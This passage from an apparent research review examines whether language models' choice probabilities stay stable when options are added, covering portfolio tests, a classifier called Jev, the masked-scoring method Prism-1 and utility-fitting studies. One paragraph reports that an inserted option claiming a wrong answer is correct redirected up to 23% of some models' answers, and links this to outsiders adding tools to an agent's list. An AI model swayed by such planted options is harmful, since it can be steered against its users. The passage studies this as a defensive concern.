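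The same models did very well on two other tests of consistency. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability every time. Eleven of the twelve scored at least 0.957 for transitivity, meaning their pairwise choices almost never formed a cycle, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. On the test of how they treated identical portfolios, the models did as poorly as they did on the stability of the odds, and nine scored below 0.1 out of 1.

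The instability remained across three wordings of the prompt. Gemma 4 scored between 0.12 and 0.28, and Llama 3.1 8B between 0.84 and 0.92.

The scores of the Claude and GPT models are probably somewhat too low. Buchanan and Foster could not read these models' probabilities, so they estimated them from repeated answers, 50 for each menu of three. Because the index uses the absolute value of D, sampling error makes stable odds look unstable. If a model's odds were always exactly 4 to 1, and a researcher estimated them from two sets of 50 answers for the pair and two sets of 50 for the larger menu, the model would score about 0.86 instead of 1. This error is too small to explain GPT-4o's score of 0.301 unless its choices were much more one-sided than 4 to 1.

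### Why decisive models score lower

The index also depends on how strongly a model responds to any difference between portfolios. Buchanan and Foster treat each logit as a utility multiplied by a scale, κ. One unit of utility is roughly one percentage point of expected return, so κ is approximately the number of nats that an extra point adds to a portfolio's log-odds. It is 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the third portfolio changes the utility gap between the other two by D_V, the index at temperature 1 is

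$$I = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(\kappa\,|D_V|)}$$

A change of one unit of utility would therefore give Llama a score of 0.98 and Gemma a score of 0.37.

Buchanan and Foster publish the scores and the scales in separate tables. The comparison below combines them for the open-weight models. The third and fifth columns are calculated from their figures and are not results they report.

| Model | Index | Equivalent shift in nats | Scale κ | Shift divided by scale |
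|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.2 |

Apart from Gemma 2, the models with larger scales have lower scores. The last column almost reverses this ranking. Gemma 4 has the worst score but the smallest change in utility, equivalent to about 2 points of expected return, while Llama 3.1 8B has the best score and a change equivalent to about 4 points. Llama's odds look stable largely because it responds weakly to everything.

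These conversions are rough because an average score doesn't convert exactly to an average shift, and because Buchanan and Foster estimated the scales from a different set of menus. The pattern also doesn't hold for the five commercial models, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has both the largest scale (1.04) and the best score.

The shift in nats is the right measure for someone who samples answers from the model, and Gemma 4's odds change about fifteenfold. The last column is more useful for judging whether the model's valuation of the two portfolios is stable.

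A training experiment shows that the scale is only part of the explanation. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same, nearly neutral attitude to risk, but with scales of 1, 2 and 4. The copies scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496, respectively. If the third portfolio had changed the utilities equally in all three, the copy with a scale of 4 would have scored about 0.80, so the formula accounts for only about a third of the fall from 0.948 to 0.496. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger scale makes a model more sensitive to the exact content of each option, so that adding a new option changes how it values the old ones.

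Training can also make the odds more stable. The training objective for these copies penalised any change in the odds between the original portfolios when a dominated one was added. Earlier copies, trained for two target risk attitudes without this penalty, scored 0.355 and 0.587. Copies trained with it scored 0.948 and 0.800, although for the first target the training examples and the scale had also changed.

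Buchanan and Foster also connect unstable odds with position bias, because the models that split probability least evenly between identical portfolios tend to have low scores. The link looks weak across all twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Ministral 3 8B put nearly all the probability on one of two identical portfolios, yet both score above 0.8. Gemma 2 splits the probability fairly evenly but scores 0.327. The two measures also share the scale factor κ, so a model with a large κ will tend to score badly on both.

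### The Jev study

A model that returns slightly different probabilities each time can seem to break Luce's axiom when it doesn't. Rajput and colleagues designed their study of Jev 1.13, the commercial decision model, to account for this. They registered their hypotheses and fixed the items and analysis code before measuring anything, then made 299,463 calls at a cost of $6.79.

Jev classified short texts. The two main datasets contained user requests, one with 77 possible intents and the other with 150, and a control dataset contained news stories with four possible topics. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label that Jev ranked highest. They asked Jev to choose between those two, then added a third label and asked again. The odds analysis covered 647 contested texts, on which Jev had given each of the first two labels at least 5% when shown the full list.

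The researchers put the three labels in all six orders and ran each menu twice. Let ΔL be the change in log-odds after the third label is added, and let n₂ and n₃ be the differences between the two runs of the smaller and the larger menu. Their measure is

$$y = \Delta L^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}$$

The subtraction works because the squared difference between two noisy runs of the same menu averages twice the noise variance. Half of n₂² + n₃² therefore estimates how much noise alone would add to ΔL². If the third label has no effect, y averages zero. The square root of the average y gives the typical size of the real shift.

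That shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 nats in the main datasets, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.22 to 1.68. Noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Even adding a news topic to a list of banking requests shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, although the topic's average probability never exceeded 0.1%.

Labels resembling the wrong answer tended to take probability from that answer, which raised the log-odds of the correct label by 0.10 nats on average. This is the similarity effect, and it rules out an attraction effect, in which the wrong answer would have gained probability. Labels resembling the correct answer had no detectable average effect when they came last in the list. Random and off-topic labels made the correct answer slightly more likely, apparently only where Jev already favoured it. This pattern would fit a sensitivity exponent slightly above 1, but Rajput and colleagues treat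 the finding as exploratory.

Neither the extra text in the request nor the names of the labels explain Jev's instability. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. Replacing the label names with neutral ones such as "Option 37", and moving the original names into the descriptions, left the shifts as large or larger.

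### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

The most informative added option was a paraphrase of the wrong label, because Luce's rule and elimination by aspects disagree about near-copies. The averages for 547 contested texts were:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.34 | – |
| After, as measured | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
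| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, rather than the half that elimination by aspects predicts. The log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong label rose by 0.37 nats, compared with 0 under Luce's rule and 0.69 under elimination by aspects. For Jev, a paraphrase is therefore a partial substitute for the original.

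Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two open models to compare scoring methods. Kev-4B scores each label separately, then rescales the scores to sum to 1. As expected, adding one label changed the model's odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, and the paraphrase lowered the correct label's probability about as much as Luce's rule predicts.

In the other baseline, Qwen3.5-4B-Base was given the whole list, and the probability of each label's full text was measured. The typical shift was 0.70 to 1.10 nats, at least twice Jev's for most kinds of added label. Adding the paraphrase changed this baseline's odds by an average of only −0.01 because large shifts in opposite directions cancelled, so the average alone would make the odds look stable.

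### Changes in the odds and changes in the answer

A large change in the odds often leaves the answer the same. If the odds of tea over coffee fall from 100 to 1 to 7 to 1, the index is 0.13, close to Gemma 4's score, but tea remains the favourite. If tea leads by 1.1 to 1 and the third option puts coffee ahead by 1.1 to 1, the favourite changes even though the index is 0.90. So the index doesn't measure how often a third option changes the model's choice.

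Rajput and colleagues report both kinds of change. The top answers below come from the dataset of 77 banking intents.

| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds | Top answer changed, all texts | Top answer changed, contested texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic, random or similar | 0.20–0.32 nats | 5–6% | 14–16% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 nats | 15% | 31% |

When the researchers repeated the original question without adding anything, the top answer changed in 1.0% of cases. Comparing the other percentages with this one slightly exaggerates the effect of the added labels, because they count a change in either of two orders, which makes a change due to noise more likely. The paraphrase figures may also include texts for which Jev chose the paraphrase itself. Those choices are consistent with Luce's axiom, since a new option can win without affecting the odds between the old ones.

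Accuracy barely changed, from 85.5% with two labels to between 85.3% and 86.1% with three, so the new errors and the new correct answers were roughly equal in number.

The shifts matter more to someone who relies on the probabilities. According to Rajput and colleagues, a shift of 0.3 nats changes a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction. A company that accepts automatic decisions only when their probability is above 0.70 could therefore accept or reject the same decision depending on which irrelevant labels are on the list.

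Teng and colleagues independently tested Jev on five question sets of their own, counting only answers that switched from one original option to another. Jev switched in 3.4% of answers when an irrelevant option was added at a random place in the list, compared with 1.3% when the same question was repeated unchanged. For Mercury Decide, a similar product, the figures were 3.5% and 0.7%.

They also tested label read-out after training Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B on about 9,100 decisions with the options in random order. Adding an option still switched 3.3% of Gemma's answers and 2.7% of Qwen's from one original option to another. About 4 percentage points of probability moved among the original options. Roughly half of that movement disappeared when the researchers averaged over all rotations of the list, so that each option appeared in every position. This suggests that much of the movement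 came from the new option shifting the others to different positions.

### Longer menus

The shifts grow as the list of options gets longer. Rajput and colleagues kept the same two labels at the top of the list and added as many as 253 others.

| Number of labels | 4 | 32 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift with off-topic labels, in nats | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Shift with related labels, in nats | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
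| Accuracy with off-topic labels | 85.2% | 84.7% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy with related labels | 85.5% | 85.5% | 83.9% |

With 255 labels, a typical shift could move a probability of 0.70 to anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.86, but accuracy fell by at most 4 percentage points. Long lists of off-topic labels also lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.31 nats on average.

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found the opposite effect in Laya, an open model that also returns one probability per option. Laya was more decisive between the same two options when the list was longer. The tests used menus of up to 35 options, with each larger menu containing the smaller ones. Each time the number of options doubled, the log-odds of the correct option over a fixed rival rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, depending on the question set and the version of the model.

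The study also tested whether pair choices predict choices from the full list. Under Luce's rule, the odds from the pairs determine an option's probability in the larger menu:

$$P(a, S) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{b \neq a} \dfrac{P(b \text{ over } a)}{P(a \text{ over } b)}}$$

If tea has a weight of 4 and coffee, juice and water have weights of 3, 2 and 1, tea's predicted probability is 1/(1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.4. Khan and colleagues combined Laya's pairwise results to predict its answers on the full menus. These predictions were fairly good for accuracy, which was within 4.7 percentage points of the real figure, but poor for confidence, with probabilities off by 9 to 23 points.

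Some of Laya's dependence on the set of options is deliberate. Its software divides the logits by a number that depends on how many options there are. For 11 or more, the released version divides by 0.5, which doubles the log-odds between any two options. With 12 options, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 74%. Laya is a small network that doesn't write text, and Khan and colleagues tested it on messages that another model wrote and labelled. The size of these effects may therefore not carry over to general language models.

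### Scoring each option without the others

If other options can't influence an option's score, the odds between two options must stay the same when a third is added. Teng and colleagues built Prism-1 on this principle. Prism-1 changes which parts of the prompt a language model can use when it processes each option.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the calculation for each token uses other tokens through a step called attention. An attention mask specifies which tokens it can use. In ordinary label read-out, the model computes a letter's probability after reading the whole list, so every option can influence it. Prism-1 instead puts each option in a separate block after a shared context, which contains the text, the question and a request to judge whether the following candidate is correct. Tokens in the tea block can use the context and earlier tokens in that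 block, but nothing from the coffee, juice or water blocks. Every block also starts at the same position number, so the network has no information about the options' order.

At the last token of each block, Prism-1 reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and computes

$$s(a) = \ln P(\text{yes} \mid a) - \ln P(\text{no} \mid a)$$

A softmax over these scores gives the choice probabilities, so the odds of tea over coffee are exp(s(tea) − s(coffee)) in every menu that contains both.

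The guarantee follows from the mask. Before the first layer, each token in the tea block depends only on its own text and position. Each layer then combines it only with the context and earlier tea tokens, which also contain nothing from the other options. The final score therefore can't depend on the other options, apart from tiny rounding errors. Conversely, Luce's theorem shows that any method that ignores order, obeys the axiom and gives every option some probability must be equivalent to a softmax over scores of this kind.

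The formula also has an interpretation for questions with one right answer. Suppose the model judges each option separately and gives it a probability p of being correct. Given that exactly one option is correct, the probability that it is a particular option is proportional to that option's p/(1 − p), the odds of "yes" over "no". Prism-1's softmax gives the same shares.

Teng and colleagues trained Prism-1 and label read-out on the same questions and compared them on five test sets. All figures are percentages, except the amount of probability moved, which is in percentage points.

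| | Gemma 4 12B, read-out | Gemma 4 12B, Prism-1 | Qwen3-8B, read-out | Qwen3-8B, Prism-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.4 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| Correct in both of two orders | 77.8 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 78.0 |
| Probability moved among original options | 3.8 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Answers that one of ten added options could redirect | 11.7 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 |

The differences in ordinary accuracy are not statistically significant, but Prism-1 is clearly better when an answer has to be correct in both orders. Its weakest result was on JevBench, a set of 139 questions of a kind missing from the training data, where it was 3.6 points less accurate with Gemma and 4.1 with Qwen. Most of those differences weren't significant either, but they may mean the method transfers less well to new tasks.

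Asking yes/no questions also stabilised Jev's odds but made its answers less accurate. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label and chose the label with the highest probability of "yes". With this method, adding labels changed the ratios between these probabilities by less than 0.02 nats, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. Ties between labels explained very little of the loss.

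Training is a likely reason for the difference. Teng and colleagues trained Prism-1's scores to rank the correct option above its rivals, whereas Jev's yes/no answers only need to indicate whether a label fits. Several labels may fit a message, and "yes" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 may not reliably show which fits better. Without training, Prism-1 answered only about 30% of validation questions correctly. A longer version, which repeats the question after every option, reached 70% with Gemma and 63% with Qwen before training, compared with 76% and 66% for label read-out.

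The method is limited as a way to study an existing model's preferences, because training the model may change them. The untrained version avoids that problem, but it measures how the model judges each drink separately, not how it chooses between drinks shown together.

### Is dependence on the menu a fault?

A model that obeys Luce's axiom can handle near-duplicates badly. Suppose it gives tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4, and then a second, identical coffee is added. The axiom keeps the odds between tea and the first coffee fixed, so tea falls to 0.43 and each coffee gets 0.29. A system that always takes the top option still chooses tea. But if the system samples its answer, the chance of coffee rises from 40% to 57% just because coffee is listed twice. A system that acts only when some option exceeds 0.5 would stop choosing tea.

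Jev violates the axiom, but its behaviour on this test is arguably better and closer to what most people would want, since adding a paraphrase of the wrong label took almost no probability from the correct one. Kev-4B kept its odds fixed, so the paraphrase lowered the correct label's probability. Teng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest merging duplicates before scoring. They argue that an added option could take probability mainly from its near-copy only if it could affect some options more than others, which would also let it change the choice between the existing options.

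That influence can be exploited. In another test, an added option claimed that a particular wrong answer was correct. With the most effective wording and position, this moved 23% of Gemma's label read-out answers, 10% of Qwen's and none of Prism-1's to the named option. Fixed odds are a useful protection for an AI agent choosing from a list of tools that outsiders can add to, even if they handle duplicates poorly.

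For some questions, an option's meaning depends on the other options. "None of the above" can't be judged alone, and neither can the odd one out in a group. In the survey example, removing "not at all important" makes "not very important" the lowest answer available, so people who would have chosen the removed answer may reasonably switch to this one. Its share can therefore rise relative to "very important" without indicating confusion. But in the example, "very important" also loses probability, which should not happen when a competing answer is removed.

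Teng and colleagues found little sign that comparing options helps a model find the right answer. They gave Prism-1 several ways to use information about rival options, and none improved its accuracy beyond the variation between training runs. Most of their questions had one correct answer that the model could recognise without seeing the alternatives. The result is therefore weak evidence about choices between drinks or portfolios, where there may be no correct answer and the task may consist entirely of comparing the options.

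None of these justifications applies to Buchanan and Foster's dominated portfolios. The prompt gives every return and risk as a number, so a third portfolio adds no information about the first two, and it duplicates neither of them. A news topic added to a list of banking requests also adds no information about the requests and duplicates none of them. In both cases, the odds between the original options still changed.

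## Do a model's pairwise choices come from a single ranking?

Estimating option weights from pairwise choices assumes that the weights are the same in every run. If a model's ranking changes from run to run, the estimated weights can badly mispredict its choices from a larger set of options, even when each run is internally consistent.

Suppose a model ranks coffee over tea over juice in 40% of runs and juice over tea over coffee in the other 60%, and always picks the highest-ranked drink available. Coffee then beats tea, tea beats juice, and coffee beats juice, each 40% of the time. A researcher who has only the first two results would estimate weights of 4 for coffee, 6 for tea and 9 for juice. These weights give tea 6/19, or 32%, of the picks from a menu of all three. But the model never picks tea from that menu, because another drink ranks above it in every run.

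The weights don't fit the third pair, since 9 and 4 imply that juice beats coffee 69% of the time and the actual figure is 60%. Refitting the weights to all three pairs doesn't correct the prediction, which is still 33% for tea. A Thurstone model with a separate amount of noise for each drink can match all three results almost exactly by making juice's value far noisier than the others, and it predicts 24% for tea.

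No number of extra answers to these three questions would settle the matter, because very different choosers can produce the same pair results:

| Chooser | Coffee over tea | Tea over juice | Coffee over juice | Menu share of coffee | Menu share of tea | Menu share of juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rankings, 40% and 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Five rankings, 20% each | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
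| Luce weights 4, 6 and 9 | 40% | 40% | 31% | 21% | 32% | 47% |

The second chooser uses every possible ranking except coffee, tea, juice.

If every run follows some ranking, the pairs still limit an option's menu share. A drink can't come first more often than it beats its toughest rival, and it misses first place only when at least one rival ranks above it. For option a in menu S, this gives

$$1-\sum_{b \neq a} P(b \text{ over } a) \;\le\; P(a, S) \;\le\; \min_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

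Tea could get anywhere from 0 to 40% of the menu picks. The range is much narrower for a clear favourite. A drink that beats each of three rivals 95% of the time must get between 85% and 95% of the menu picks. Pairwise choices are therefore least informative about menu picks when the options are closely matched, as they have to be in a useful experiment.

The sensitivity exponent can also fail to reveal the problem. The odds of coffee to juice are 2 to 3 both when the model chooses between just those two and when it chooses from the larger menu, so the pair gives an exponent of 1, as it would if the model obeyed Luce's axiom.

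### Utilities fitted to pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single scale of values could account for a model's choices among 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked each model to reply A or B for the one it would prefer.

In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report 20 answers per pair, ten in each order. Testing all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so by default they used 2N log₂ N pairs for N events, or about 9,000 here, and a program selected the most informative ones. They then fitted a Thurstone model in which each event x has an average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

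$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred event in 92.0% of pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. On average, 90.3% of GPT-4o's answers to a pair favoured the same event. The random model reached 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers usually don't split evenly. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

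These results are strong evidence of a consistent order, but accuracy here measures only whether the predicted winner is right. A prediction of 51% counts as correct even when the real figure is 99%. In the example with two rankings, a scale that puts juice above tea and tea above coffee would score 100% because it predicts the winner of every pair, but it doesn't show that tea's menu share is zero.

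### The free-choice test

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities fitted to pairwise choices predict a model's answers to open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. They counted how often the model's free-text answer was the option with the highest fitted utility.

This happened in more than 60% of questions for the largest models, and the score rose with general ability. For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, Mazeika and colleagues report a score of 36.6%, which fell to 30.0% after they trained the model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

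Researchers dispute what such utilities mean, but the test does show that pairwise choices carry over to some extent to a different kind of question. It provides much less evidence about the options below the top, because a score of a little over 60% is compatible both with a model that spreads its answers across the options and with one that always names its favourite. Suppose there are ten paintings and the favourite beats each of the others 95% of the time. A model that followed Luce's rule would name the favourite in 68% of its answers and spread the rest over the other nine. A model that always named its favourite could get the same score if the fitted utilities identified that favourite correctly in 68% of questions.

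The misses would help to tell them apart. If four options have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a graded chooser's misses should go to the second, third and fourth options in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. But the score counts a miss the same whether the model chose the second-best option or the worst. Even a perfect score would show only that the model rarely chooses the runners-up, and the evidence for their order and spacing would still come entirely from the pairwise choices. To measure that order and spacing, a researcher would have to ask each question many times and compare how often the model chose each option with how often the fitted utilities predict it would.

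Some misses may also have causes other than preference. An open question doesn't list the options, so a painting the model would choose if the prompt named it may lose because the model rarely produces its title.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that one scale of values isn't enough to predict a model's preferences. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on driverless cars. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings.

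A test of the Bradley-Terry model could fail merely because the noise had a different shape. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested a weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, then

$$P(a \text{ over } c) \ge \max\big[P(a \text{ over } b),\; P(b \text{ over } c)\big]$$

Under strong stochastic transitivity, if tea beats coffee 70% of the time and coffee beats juice 80% of the time, tea must beat juice at least 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would require about 90%. Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever each option has a fixed value plus independent noise with the same distribution for every option, because the gap in value between tea and juice is at least as large as the gap between tea and coffee or between coffee and juice.

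Passing the test doesn't prove that there is one ranking, so it is less informative than failing. The chooser with two rankings passes because each of its pairs splits 60 to 40.

Chawla and colleagues measured how far each triple of items fell short of the condition and averaged the shortfalls. Sampling error produces some shortfall even when the condition holds, so they also simulated 1,000 datasets in which a pair's result depended only on the difference between the two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. It remained significantly larger when they analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling across prompts does not explain the gap. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather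 than the athlete.

In the analysis of separate prompts, the typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With so many answers, even small departures are statistically significant.

The test also doesn't exclude two explanations. First, the noise may differ between items. Chawla and colleagues list the Thurstone model from *Utility Engineering* among the models that their test covers, but that model gives each event its own variance, so it need not satisfy the condition. Suppose the values of coffee and tea are close together and vary little, while the value of juice varies a lot. Coffee could beat tea 92% of the time, tea could beat juice 51% of the time, and coffee could beat juice only 54% of the time, even though the average values form a single ranking. A model's choices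 might well be noisier for an obscure isotope than for a common one.

The letters may also create violations, even within every fixed wording and order. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for all the prompts about that pair. A model that favours some letters would then lean towards a in one pair and towards b in the next, for reasons unrelated to the items. Foster found a strong letter effect in one model. Drawing new letters for every answer would remove most of this risk.

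### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings, each internally consistent. Such a mixture can produce cycles, a paradox known to voting theorists since Condorcet. If a third of runs rank tea over coffee over juice, a third coffee over juice over tea, and a third juice over tea over coffee, then tea beats coffee, coffee beats juice and juice beats tea, each in two thirds of runs.

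Their statistical model combines up to five sets of Bradley-Terry weights:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{v_{ak}}{v_{ak}+v_{bk}}\right]$$

Here π_k is the share of answers that use set k, v_ak is the weight of option a in that set, and α_k is the chance that a coin flip replaces a real comparison. The coin flips allow for models whose answers describe the choice between two unpleasant options as random.

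The effective number of rankings is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

It is 1 if a single set accounts for all the answers, 2 if two sets have equal shares, and 1.96 for the 40–60 example. The estimates were:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
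| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. The fitting method runs several random searches through the possible parameter values, and in the four starred cases the searches gave different results, covered too few values or ran into numerical errors. Repeating the fit could change these four estimates. Of the other 24 estimates, nine are close to 1 and fifteen lie between 1.88 and 4.89.

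Even the converged numbers depend on the statistical model. The first table above shows two choosers with identical pair results but effective numbers of 1.96 and 5. Using 50 items provides far more data to separate such cases, but the method still relies on the Bradley-Terry form and on a prior that favours few rankings. Several estimates are also close to the maximum of five, and the method was less accurate with five rankings in tests on simulated data.

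Chawla and colleagues ran a better check by leaving out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicting the choices on them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. They attribute the small gains to the models having nearly a single ranking on those tasks, but they also estimated more than one ranking for five of seven models on jokes and four of seven on populations. In those cases the additional rankings seem to improve the predictions little.

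A single ranking fits Gemma 4 31B's choices on three tasks, yet the transitivity test rejects a single noisy ranking on the same three. A model can therefore fail the test without any sign of several rankings, which makes it more plausible that unequal noise or letter effects partly explain such failures.

The most convincing evidence for several rankings comes from a factual comparison, the size of US cities. Denver is the 19th largest. Two of DeepSeek's fitted rankings, with a combined share of 41%, place it third, while the ranking with the largest share places it 41st. A single fitted scale would put Denver somewhere in between. But if one of these rankings determined each whole answer, the model would often name Denver as the largest of ten mid-sized cities. The single scale would then underestimate how often the model picks Denver, the reverse of the error for tea, because an option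 that some rankings put near the top and others near the bottom is chosen from a menu more often than its average position suggests.

No one has checked that prediction, because the study offered only pairs. Each answer also records just one comparison, so the data can't show that any run follows a complete ranking. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave "as if" they had several orderings. Qwen 2.5 14B writes no reasoning trace, so it probably doesn't settle on a ranking before it picks a letter, and the mixture of orderings may only summarize how its probabilities vary from pair to pair. A model that writes a reasoning trace could settle on a ranking there, for example by choosing one moral principle early and applying it to all the options.

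### Why other tests find fewer violations

Buchanan and Foster's near-perfect transitivity scores for portfolio choices don't contradict these results, because those scores count only cycles. If a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c 60% of the time, there is no cycle, but the triple falls 30 percentage points short of strong stochastic transitivity. The portfolios also differed only in their stated return and risk, so any fixed trade-off between the two gives a consistent order. Two people in a moral dilemma can differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, and a model may weigh these features differently in different pairs.

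A test on moral values seems at first to find much more disorder. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two short situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike and a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. Each set had one situation per principle, which made 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets, ranging from the most to the least severe violations, and presented each in two orders. This produced 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all.

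The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the two digits. In every model, these added up to at least 98% on average. The table shows how many of the 12 sets met each of three criteria. The first requires the majority choices in all 21 pairs to fit a single ranking. The second also requires each majority choice to have a probability of at least 0.9. The third requires some mixture of rankings, of any number and in any proportions, to reproduce all 21 probabilities.

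| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking, every pair at least 0.9 | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues describe the structure as partial and unstable, but a single cycle is enough to fail a set of 35 triples. They list 39 cycles among 2,100 triples, or about 1.9%, and 15 of the 24 failed sets have only one. If choices were random, a quarter of triples would form cycles, and only about one set in 400 would fit a single ranking. The observed rate per triple is not far from the under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found for the largest models.

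The mixture criterion is also very strict when choices are nearly certain. If a ranks above b in a share p of runs and b above c in a share q, both must hold in at least p + q − 1 of them, so

$$P(a \text{ over } c) \ge P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) - 1$$

If two pairs have probabilities of 0.999, a mixture of rankings requires at least 0.998 for the third, so a value of 0.99 fails. This is why no mixture fits one of Llama 4's sets, even though every pair in it favours the same ranking by at least 9 to 1. The test requires an exact match, while Chawla and colleagues ask whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking, so a mixture can fail the exact test and still do well on theirs. They didn't test whether any mixture could reproduce their data exactly.

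Wasson and colleagues call any mixture of rankings a "general random utility model", but Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" for one set of values with independent noise. Rejecting a model of the second kind therefore doesn't rule out a mixture of rankings.

The more serious problem in the moral test is presentation order. Each set used only one order, so position effects remain in the probabilities. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the ranking or the list of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from the worst violation to the second least bad. A ranking from one order may reflect position as well as moral content. If every pair listed the principles in the same overall sequence, a model that always picked the first situation would appear to have a perfectly consistent ranking.

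Averaging each model's 12 sets made the choices look much more orderly. Four of the five models then had both a single ranking and a mixture that fit their choices, including Gemini, which had no such mixture in any individual set. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of aggregation and say that the pooled rankings match no individual set. The claim about individual sets holds for DeepSeek and Grok but is wrong for GPT-5.2, which gave its pooled ranking in the fourth set in both orders.

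If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average must fit one too, but the average can also fit when the individual sets don't. *Utility Engineering* averages over only the two orders of each pair, which removes some position effects that Wasson and colleagues left in. A smooth scale of utilities may therefore describe the average without describing the model's choices in either order.

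## Can a model choose in proportion to stated probabilities?

If a model chooses tea far more often than coffee, it may strongly prefer tea, or it may have a milder preference that its choices exaggerate. Stating the probabilities in the prompt removes this ambiguity. If researchers tell the model to choose tea with probability 0.4 and coffee with probability 0.6, they know the correct shares and can attribute any departure from them to how the model carries out the instruction.

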